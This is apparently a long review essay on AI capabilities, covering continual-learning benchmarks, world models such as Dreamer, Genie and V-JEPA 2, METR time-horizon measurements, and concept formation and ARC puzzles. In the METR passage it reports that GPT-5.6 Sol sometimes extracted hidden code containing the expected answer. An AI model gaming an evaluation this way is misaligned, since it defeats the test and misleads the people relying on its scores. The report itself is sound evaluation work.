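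*Nested Learning* aims to let a model accumulate knowledge during use. Behrouz and colleagues observe that in an ordinary Transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the layers that store knowledge from training never change during use. They propose a chain of blocks that update at speeds between these two, each changing its weights after a set number of tokens. One block might update every 100 tokens, another every 10,000 and a third every million. If new material overwrites something in a faster block, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back.

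They built this idea into a model called Hope and tested it on learning new languages, adding new categories to a classifier and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. They call the results promising and the designs proofs of concept. They describe human memory as having two stages, a rapid one soon after the event and a later one in which the brain replays the event offline, and they deliberately model only the first. Hope therefore has no replay, which is how old knowledge is protected in complementary learning systems theory. It uses the different speeds of its blocks to protect old knowledge instead.

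### Tests of memory for long conversations

Researchers usually test systems in ordinary use by giving them a long record of conversations and asking questions about it. One such benchmark, LoCoMo, has 10 long conversations, and researchers commonly use 1,540 questions about them. Some questions need one fact, some need several combined, and others concern the order of events. *CueMem* (2026) reports that plain retrieval answered 74.3% correctly and that MemoryOS, a purpose-built memory system, answered 75.8%. MemoryOS did better on questions about time (78% against 69%) but worse on single facts (76% against 80%), perhaps because condensing a conversation preserves its outline but drops details.

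*MemOps* (2026) describes a benchmark of conversations among several people, on which plain retrieval again matched learned memory systems. This is probably because the learned systems discard cues, such as who said what, when they first process a conversation.

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) includes a baseline in which the model receives the full conversation history. On LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions, each with its own history, this baseline answered 22.2% correctly. It scored 24.4% on a second benchmark with 20 conversations and 400 questions. These scores come from one answering model with a context window of 138,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about the best models. They do show that a model cannot always use a text that fits in its window.

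In *DiaLong*, Bianchi, Aslan and Saito (2026) use a simpler test. They give the model 100 long dialogues and ask it to mark 40 statements about each as true or false. They conclude that both recent LLMs and add-on memory methods still need work.

Most of these tests ask for facts, which sets a fairly low standard. The user who sold her car wants the system to use that fact and suggest a trip she can make by train. *UTILMEM* (2026) tests this kind of use with tasks that require a long piece of writing based on hints scattered over many conversations. It also adds whole conversations that resemble the relevant ones but have no bearing on the request. Earlier research found that irrelevant text distracts language models and that they may overlook useful text depending on its position in the context window.

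### Tests of learning on the job

Recalling a conversation is different from getting better at a job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement directly. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory searches per question. The database has misleading names, and it stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that learns these oddities needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

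To separate learning from ability, the researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. They define the normalised gain as

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system's gain was about 25%.

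| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the context window | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, a coding harness | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that it wrote itself | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the context window | 20.1% | $18.40 |
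| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes that it wrote itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. The full history did produce the top score, but its advantage depends on the model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 tied with the full history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from notes (9.4%) than from the full history (6.2%), a difference within the margin of error. Sonnet's notes carried over best when conditions changed, although Sonnet then adapted less well to what was new.

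Some failures had little to do with storage. Agents kept wrong early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them. In a task about disease studies, no system learned much, even though experts had confirmed that there was something to learn.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is a harder test of newer models. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels. An agent must pass one level to unlock the next, and later levels draw on what it learned earlier, such as a client's preferences or the right way to use a tool. The best of 17 configurations, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the levels. Giving agents feedback after a failure and one more try produced a median improvement of 5.3 percentage points.

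These completion rates reflect both what an agent learns and the ability it already had. An agent may fail the third level because the work is hard, and it then loses the fourth and fifth as well. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) helps separate learning from ability by comparing agents that write reusable skills for themselves with agents that do each task independently, across five series of 100 tasks.

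*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents with frozen weights on 97 banking customer requests. The test withholds the bank's rules, so the agents have to discover them. In published results, leading models scored about 25%. When researchers put the necessary documents directly into the prompt, the best models still scored only about 40%. Better notes and retrieval could therefore close part of the gap, but most of the failures remained even when the models had the right text.

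### Whether notes are enough or the weights must change

The case for long contexts and notes begins with the definition of learning. The *Continual Learning Exam* describes an agent by its weights θ and its stored state s, which includes notes and saved skills. An experience e leads to an update

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

and an agent with frozen weights changes only s. If it does its job better next month because of a note, it has learned in the sense that matters to an employer. Notes also have practical advantages. A person can read a note, correct it or delete it, and can keep one client's information away from another's. Adding a note cannot damage the model's existing skills in the way that retraining can. And in the comparison by Asawa and colleagues, the highest gain went to a system that simply kept its history.

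Behrouz and colleagues argue the opposite in *Nested Learning*. A model loses whatever it picked up from its context window once the text is gone, and longer windows only delay this while requiring more computation. People also can't put everything they know into words. A radiologist with ten years' experience could not write notes that would make a student her equal by the next morning, because much of her skill lies in judgements she can't spell out. Hassabis's wish for a model that changes over time fits this view.

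The test results are consistent with both views. The banking failures show that having the right text is not enough, but the cause could be weak reasoning, which updating the weights would not necessarily fix. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights, and their tasks ran to tens of problems, while an employee meets thousands in a year. Over tens of problems, keeping the full history is the strongest simple option. Over months, the history would outgrow the context window and the agent would have to select from it or compress it, which several of the dedicated memory systems did poorly.

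The methods that do change weights also have limits. The evidence for elastic weight consolidation comes from digit recognition and video games, a Titans-style memory typically resets with each new text, and Hope is a proof of concept. A fair comparison would give two copies of the same strong model the same year of work, with one learning through changes to its weights and the other through notes. It would then test both on new problems and on everything they could do at the start.

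## Can AI systems imagine situations and plan with them?

People draw on past events to work out what could happen next, and Hassabis's research on amnesia suggested that the brain uses some of the same mechanisms for remembering and imagining. Imagination here means constructing a situation that is not present, such as a holiday or the position after a chess move. A planner needs it because even a complete record of the past does not contain the result of an action that nobody has tried.

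### The link between imagination and memory

In 2007 Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Seralynne Vann and Eleanor Maguire tested five people who had become amnesic as adults after damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The researchers gave each patient short prompts and asked them to describe in detail the scene they imagined. *From memory to prospection* quotes one prompt, "Imagine you're lying on a white sandy beach in a beautiful tropical bay". Healthy volunteers described rich, connected scenes, but some patients could imagine only the sky.

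The patients mainly had trouble with the spatial layout of imagined scenes. They could name things that belong on a beach, but their descriptions did not combine these into one coherent space. This would be surprising if the hippocampus only stored memories, because describing an invented beach does not require recalling any particular day.

Hassabis and Maguire concluded that the hippocampus helps to construct coherent scenes, and that remembering, imagining and navigating all depend on this. A competing theory is that people imagine the future by recombining details of past experiences, so a patient who cannot retrieve those details has nothing to combine. A third idea is that the patients cannot project themselves into another time. According to *The Hippocampus*, this third idea does not explain why they also fail to imagine scenes that involve neither the future nor themselves.

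Researchers dispute this finding. In 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues reported that patients with damage limited to the hippocampus could imagine future events normally, and suggested that other patients' difficulties came from damage elsewhere in the brain. One of the five original patients, P01, had also done well. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, note that he had lost half the volume of both hippocampi and had dense amnesia, but that the remaining tissue was still active in brain scans. Researchers also disagree about HC, a patient who has had hippocampal damage since early in life. One group found that she could not imagine future events, while *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that she could.

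Some kinds of imagination survive damage to the hippocampus. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, gave patients two tasks about how events could have gone differently. The patients could take a sequence of events apart, change it and find plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people. The evidence therefore links the hippocampus much more strongly to building scenes than to working through alternatives.

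Experiments on rats seemed to reveal part of the mechanism. Place cells replay a route after a rat has run it, but George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa recorded them before the rats had seen a new track. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* reports that in many bursts of activity, the cells already fired in the order they later followed on the track. Researchers call this earlier sequence "preplay". For example, five cells might fire in the order 1 to 5 while a rat rests, and the rat might then pass through their five places in the same order.

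The best support for interpreting preplay as the rat imagining its route comes from *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, a 2015 study in which rats could see a part of the track they had not yet visited. Their cells preplayed routes through the arm where the experimenters had shown them food, and the rats later preferred that arm. But sequences leading away from the food were about as common as sequences leading to it, which fits planning less well.

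A simpler explanation of preplay is that the brain has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns one to each new place. *Ripples Make Waves* describes this kind of priming as far more plausible than forward planning. The 2024 computer model in *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* supports this explanation, because its cells, which had random, clustered connections, produced preplay without any map of the new place. Preplay is therefore weak evidence that rats imagine, and copying it would not be enough to give an AI system the ability to plan.

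### Habits and plans

Psychologists have a clearer test for whether an animal plans. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they paired the food with a drug that caused nausea. When the rats could next press the lever, those with modest training pressed it less, although pressing had never made them ill, but those with much more training kept pressing.

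The first group behaved as if they predicted that pressing would bring food and then judged the food to be bad. The second group behaved as if pressing had a stored value that had not yet been updated. Reinforcement learning has the same division. A model-free system such as DQN stores how good each action has been. A model-based system predicts what each action will lead to and calculates its value from that, so it can respond at once when the goal or the circumstances change. Planning takes more computation, which is one reason to drive to work by habit and plan a route only when the road is closed.

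A planner runs a loop:

1. **Predict.** A model of the world takes the current situation and a possible action, and produces the situation that would follow. The planner can repeat this to look several steps ahead.
2. **Evaluate.** It scores the predicted situations by how much reward they contain or how close they are to the goal.
3. **Choose.** It takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. **Repeat.** It observes what really happened and plans again from there.

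The loop has two weaknesses. First, the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. A robot with ten possible movements at each step has 100,000 possible sequences of five steps, so most planners can examine only the promising ones. Second, errors build up. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps in a row are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model could cover the same period in ten longer steps, each still 99% accurate, the chance would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

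This is why many researchers want models that predict at a coarser scale. Someone planning a trip from London to Rome thinks of a train, a flight and a taxi, not each footstep. It is hard to keep each jump 99% accurate, though, because a prediction about the next hour is usually less certain than one about the next second. Planning again after every action also helps, because the planner then acts only on the first and most reliable part of each prediction.

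### From Dyna to Dreamer

Richard Sutton combined learning from experience with learning from a model in Dyna, which he introduced around 1990. After every real step, a Dyna agent updates its values in the ordinary way and records in its model what the action led to. It then picks earlier situations at random, uses its model to predict what would follow, and updates its values from these simulated steps. In a small maze from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, an agent needed about 25 runs to find a near-best route without simulated steps, but only about three with 50 simulated steps for every real one.

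AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, uses its model at the moment of choosing. It doesn't have to learn the model because the rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move. Its neural networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and the search decides which continuation to examine next by giving each move a a score:

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

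Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, and P(a) is the probability the network initially gave it. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried two moves 100 times in all. Move A has Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and 80 tries, so it scores 0.50 + 0.4 × 10/81 = 0.55. Move B has Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and 20 tries, so it scores 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.59. The search tries B next, even though A has a higher average evaluation, because it has tried B much less often. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

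Most of life has no rule book. MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, learns its own model and searches in it. One network turns the current observation into a list of numbers, the hidden state s₀. A second network g predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward for an action, and a third network f predicts the value of a state and the likely good moves:

(r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k)
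(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, but not what the board or screen will look like, so its hidden state can leave out anything irrelevant to those predictions. It matched the program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without using the rules inside its search, and it set a new record across 57 Atari games. The drawback is that the model is tied to one goal. For example, if the hidden state has discarded the colour of the walls, it is no use when the next task is to find the red room.

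The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, keep more information. Dreamer compresses each image into a state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the game will continue. It also learns to rebuild the image from the state, so the state has to retain what the scene looks like. The program then generates short imagined sequences and uses them to train its policy, the part that chooses actions. Like Dyna, Dreamer uses imagination to improve its policy in advance, and during real play the policy chooses actions without searching.

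DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. To reach diamonds, a player must gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground, which takes thousands of actions. DreamerV3 imagines only about 15 steps at a time. It can learn such a long task because it adds an estimate of all later reward at the end of every imagined sequence, and because the game rewarded it at 12 milestones along the way. It learned from imagined experience but never planned the whole route to the diamond in advance.

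Dreamer 4, from later in 2025, learned Minecraft entirely from recordings of people playing and practised only inside its own world model. It obtained diamonds in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. The method matters despite this low rate because a robot that could practise in imagination would break far fewer things while learning.

### World models trained on video

The newest systems learn from enormous amounts of video and aim to work in many settings. They differ mainly in what they predict.

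Google DeepMind's Genie models predict pixels. A user describes a place in words and then moves through it while the model generates each frame. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model produces 24 frames a second at 720p, about 22 million pixels a second, and stays consistent for a few minutes. Buntz (2025) explains in *Google’s Genie 3 breaks through the real-time barrier for AI world models* that for each frame the model goes back over everything the user has done so far. This lets it show the same street when the user turns round, although it has no explicit three-dimensional map.

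Genie 4 followed in October 2026 with sound, more convincing people and better physics. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* says it can hold a scene steady for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That implies a one-minute limit for Genie 3, not the "few minutes" claimed for it, but the two figures may measure different things. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the remaining problems, which include objects that change or vanish during a simulation and difficulty modelling several people or machines acting at once. Both problems matter for planning. For example, a robot that imagines putting a cup in a cupboard needs the cup to be there when it imagines opening the door again.

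In one demonstration, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan for a robot, and Genie 4 simulates the robot carrying it out. To plan with Genie, the system would also have to simulate several different plans, judge which one ended best, and perform better in a real kitchen or laboratory as a result. Google DeepMind gives no success rate for this.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, can imagine situations and plan with them for simple tasks. It predicts abstract features, which are lists of numbers that its network computes from a video. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* describes a network with 1.2 billion weights, trained in two stages. In the first stage, it learned to predict the features of missing parts of videos from more than a million hours of video. In the second, it learned how a robot arm's movements change the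 camera image from only 62 hours of recordings.

When the robot has to move an object, it receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the features that each of many possible movements would produce, makes the movement whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture, and looks again. Robots in Meta's laboratories picked up objects and put them down in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, according to Finance News Network's *Meta unveils V-JEPA 2, a powerful AI "world model"*. This is impressive because the researchers had not trained the system on those laboratories or objects. But they supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the object in the gripper, so a person had already done the long-range planning.

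Planning with abstract features was also faster. Meta's researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with a planner that used Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, while the Cosmos planner took about four minutes.

### Tests of whether video models understand physics

An AI-generated video can look realistic but show something that wouldn't happen. Saman Motamed and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed situations such as a row of falling dominoes or a weight landing on a pillow. A model is given the opening of a film and generates the next five seconds. Its score depends on how closely the result matches the real footage, and 100% means the two differ no more than two real takes of the same event. The best model at first scored just under 30%. OpenAI's video generator Sora scored 10%, although its videos were the hardest to tell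 from real ones. The Chinese company Sand AI later reported 56% for its model MAGI-1, so scores can rise quickly.

An experiment by Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) suggests why generated video can look realistic but get the physics wrong. They trained video generators on simple simulated shapes that moved and collided, where the correct answer follows from a few equations. The generators were almost perfect for speeds and sizes like those in their training videos. But when the researchers trained them only on slow and fast balls, a ball of medium speed tended to drift towards one of those speeds. A generator trained only on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a blue square. It had apparently matched the ball to the most similar training case, giving colour more weight than shape, instead of learning a general law of motion.

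Other tests measure surprise, as psychologists do with babies. Researchers show the model two nearly identical videos, one of which contains something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model scores a point if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score about 50%. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that the first V-JEPA scored 98% on one such test, while models that predicted pixels and language models that could process video scored near chance.

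The same laboratory then built a harder test, IntPhys 2, with more complex scenes. Most models again scored close to 50%, while people were nearly perfect. Meta announced the test together with V-JEPA 2 and acknowledged that this model was also well behind people, who reached up to 95% on Meta's three new tests. The 98% therefore probably reflects simple scenes as well as a good method, which makes it weaker support for predicting abstract features than it first appears. These results are from 2025, and Genie 4's better physics may change this conclusion for generated video.

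### LeCun's case against relying on language models

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, thinks that a machine with human-level intelligence must predict in abstract space and that LLMs will not reach that level. He set out an alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, a cost module scores them, and the actor revises its proposal to lower the cost. The design also includes a short-term memory and a module that adapts all the others to the task.

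The world model in this design is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which is where V-JEPA gets its name. Let x be what the system sees now, y what it will see later, and a the action in between. An encoder turns each view into features, and the training program reduces the error

‖Enc(y) − Pred(Enc(x), a)‖²

The error is measured only on features, so the encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable. A model that predicts pixels for a windy day has to predict where every leaf will be, and it will be wrong about nearly all of them. A JEPA can instead record that the tree is swaying. However, an encoder that gave every video the same features would have zero error, even though those features would contain no information about the video. V-JEPA avoids this by computing Enc(y) with a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

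LeCun also wants to stack several of these predictors, with the higher ones making coarser predictions over longer periods. This would provide the ten long jumps in place of the 100 short ones. V-JEPA 2 plans at a single scale, so nobody has yet shown that a stack can make accurate long jumps in the physical world. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI, to pursue world models. It raised $1.03 billion, according to *World Models*, an essay by De Witte, who runs a competing firm.

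One of LeCun's two main arguments against LLMs is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, he estimates, takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. A person would need many thousands of years to read that text. He infers that most of what a child knows about the world comes from watching it. The comparison is rough because what we see changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes carry little new information. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that some physical knowledge never gets into text.

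His other argument is that errors compound. If each word an LLM produces has a probability e of leading it off course, an n-word answer stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. Models now often write that a step was wrong and go back, and an agent that runs the program it wrote receives any error message.

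One reply to LeCun is that language models already simulate and search in text. In an early example from 2023, Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to get 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass. It solved 74% when they had it search in text, proposing several first steps, judging which could still lead to 24, and continuing from the best ones.

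Since then, developers have trained models by reinforcement learning to try, check and abandon approaches within one long answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write anything before answering. Models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. With room to write and tools to use, the same generation of models can do software tasks that take people many hours. The tasks are different, so the ratio means little, but these models clearly rely on writing for a large part of their planning.

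Search in text works best where a few symbols capture everything that matters, as in algebra or a computer program. It works less well for questions such as whether a full tray will tip if someone lifts it from one side, because nobody writes down all the details that decide the answer. Amnesic patients showed a similar split. They could work out how events might have gone differently but struggled to imagine a scene such as a beach. LeCun may well be right that physical planning needs something that text does not supply, but he could still be wrong that language models cannot do the planning. Genie 4's robot demonstration, in which a language model plans and a video model simulates, is a small step towards combining the two.

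### What long tasks reveal about planning

There is no standard test of how far ahead an AI system can plan. The nearest thing is a measurement by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task of length t is

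p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of four hours.

In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Planning ability is one plausible reason for the growth. If a model had a constant chance of making an error it couldn't recover from, it would need about a 96% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work to have an even chance of completing a 16-hour task.

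The exact figure is uncertain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks left that were too hard for the model (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cheating can also distort the figure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted such cases. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

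Models have much shorter horizons on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview with what Google and OpenAI have published about their internal research tasks. He estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. But METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which office work often lacks.

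The type of task is a better guide than its length to what an agent can do. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Across all lengths, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing.

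None of these figures measures imagination directly. A coding agent can often do without it, because instead of predicting what a program will do, it can run the program, read the error and try again as often as necessary. A surgeon, a city planner or a robot carrying a glass cannot work like that, because they can't always undo their mistakes. An agent could therefore reach a horizon of several days through trial and error while being poor at foreseeing what an irreversible action would do.

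METR's newer tasks come closer to testing foresight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, which requires anticipating how models the designer has not tested will behave. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier.

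## Do AI systems form concepts that carry over to new situations?

DeepMind had to train MuZero separately for Go, chess and shogi, so nothing it learned in chess carried over to Go. People carry over more of what they learn. Hassabis gives the example of an experienced player who brings rules of thumb to a new board game, and explains that such knowledge has to be "abstracted away from the perceptual details of where you learned it from".

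Hassabis sees concepts as the key to transfer because they keep what two situations share and drop how each one looks. The trick that players call a fork is an example. In noughts and crosses, a player can win by making two lines of two at once, because the opponent can block only one. In chess, a knight can attack the king and the queen at the same time, and the opponent has to save the king. Someone who remembers the first trick as a pattern of crosses can't use it in chess, but someone who thinks of it as making two threats when the opponent can answer only one can look for it in any new game.

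### Recognising, applying and forming a concept

Recognizing a category, applying a rule and forming a concept are different abilities, and a system can have some without the others. Recognition means assigning a new case to a known category, such as spotting the knight in an unfamiliar chess set. Applying a rule means using it in cases nobody has seen before. For example, a program that contains the rules of chess can list a knight's legal moves in any position. Forming a concept means working out what a few examples have in common, as a beginner does who loses three games to forks and then starts to see them coming.

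Computers have always been able to apply rules that a programmer wrote down. In the 2010s neural networks became good at recognising categories, usually after thousands of labelled examples. Neither ability is enough to do what Hassabis does when he plays a new board game, because nobody tells him which of his old lessons apply.

By 2017, AI systems could apply what they had learned to new tasks in some narrow cases. Hassabis and colleagues cited progressive networks, which used what they had learned in one video game to learn another quickly. The same method transferred skills from a simulated robot arm to a real one, which greatly shortened training on the real arm. But the two arms had a lot in common, and the network still needed training in each new setting.

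### A possible brain code for concepts

The 2017 review's best lead on transfer came from a brain-imaging experiment on grid cells, which lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Unlike a place cell, which typically fires in one spot in a room, a grid cell fires in many spots that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Together, grid cells give the brain something like a coordinate system.

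In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens tested whether people use such a code for things that are not places. Their volunteers learned about pictures of birds whose necks and legs varied in length. Each bird corresponds to a point on a plane, with neck length along one axis and leg length along the other, so a bird whose neck grows while its legs shrink moves diagonally. In a brain scanner, the volunteers watched a bird change shape and imagined how the change would continue.

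A hexagonal pattern looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees. If grid cells map the plane of birds, the brain signal should therefore rise and fall six times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle:

signal = baseline + b cos(6(θ − φ))

where θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the grid, and b is the strength of the effect. The researchers found this sixfold pattern in the entorhinal cortex and in several other regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex.

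Hassabis and colleagues thought that grid codes might suit conceptual knowledge because they divide a space efficiently, which could help a planner find subgoals. If the brain uses one code for many spaces, it could also reuse skills such as finding a short cut. Their caution about the finding was justified, because a scanner averages over huge numbers of cells, so the sixfold signal is only indirect evidence of what single cells do. The birds in the experiment also vary smoothly along two dimensions, much as positions on a floor do. A concept such as "two threats, one reply" has no obvious axes, so the experiment gives little idea of how a brain might store it.

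### Can neural networks combine parts they already know?

A concept is most useful when it combines freely with others. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain the ability to combine concepts this way. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A program that works with symbols handles both sentences automatically, because it stores something like LOVES(x, y) and any name fits either slot. A neural network might learn one sentence and fail on the other, depending on its training examples.

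They anticipated the reply that engineers could build a network with slots and symbols, and said such a network would only be a way of running a symbolic program on different hardware. On their account, a network either lacks the ability or has it because of a symbolic design. This argument leaves out the possibility that a network could learn to combine parts without anyone building in the slots.

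Hassabis and colleagues pointed to a network that could read from and write to a separate memory. It learned to find the shortest route on an underground map and to rearrange blocks to match a goal. Fodor, Pylyshyn and others had argued that such problems needed symbols.

Lake and colleagues' case for more human-like machines includes a test with unfamiliar handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed people one example of a character and asked them to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a program that represented characters as combinations of pen strokes and 8% for a deep network. The program's result shows how much reusable parts can help a learner that sees only one example, but its designers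 had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes.

Networks soon improved through "learning to learn". Researchers train a network on thousands of small problems, each with only a few examples, instead of one large problem. Because the training rewards learning from a few examples, the network gets better at it.

Lake and Marco Baroni applied this to combining learned words in new ways in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They had earlier shown that standard networks could learn "jump" and "walk twice" but then fail on "jump twice". Each exercise in the new training used a different invented language. In one exercise, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle, and "dax fep" three red circles. The network has to work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. In the next exercise "fep" may mean something else, so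 memorising its meaning doesn't help.

After this training, the network handled new languages about as well as people, who answered roughly 81% correctly, and it made some of the same mistakes. It still failed on commands that needed longer outputs than it had practised. The result is good evidence against the claim that a network must have symbols built in, but the network combined parts only in ways close to those it was trained on. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also object that the researchers had put the structure into the exercises instead of the network.

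### A small ARC puzzle

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can form a rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

A tiny version could use single rows, with each digit standing for a colour:

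- 2 5 7 becomes 5
- 4 4 6 4 4 becomes 6
- 9 3 6 becomes ?

Someone looking at the colours will probably notice that the answer is the middle cell, and choose 3. But another rule also fits both examples. It picks the second smallest of the digits that occur least often, or the only one if there is just one. In the first row every digit occurs once, and 5 is the second smallest. In the second row only 6 occurs once. This rule gives 6 for the third row.

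The second rule depends on 9 being larger than 3, although the digits are only names for colours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave exactly this rule for a real puzzle about the middle of a row, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The model's answer happened to be correct, so the usual scoring would have counted the puzzle as solved.

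### Three versions and their scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has published harder versions as AI systems improved. The comparison below comes from the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | The same, with several rules or steps to combine | Play an unfamiliar game without instructions |
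| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes, with a limit of about 20 |
| What counts | Correct grids | Correct grids | Levels completed, and how few moves they took |

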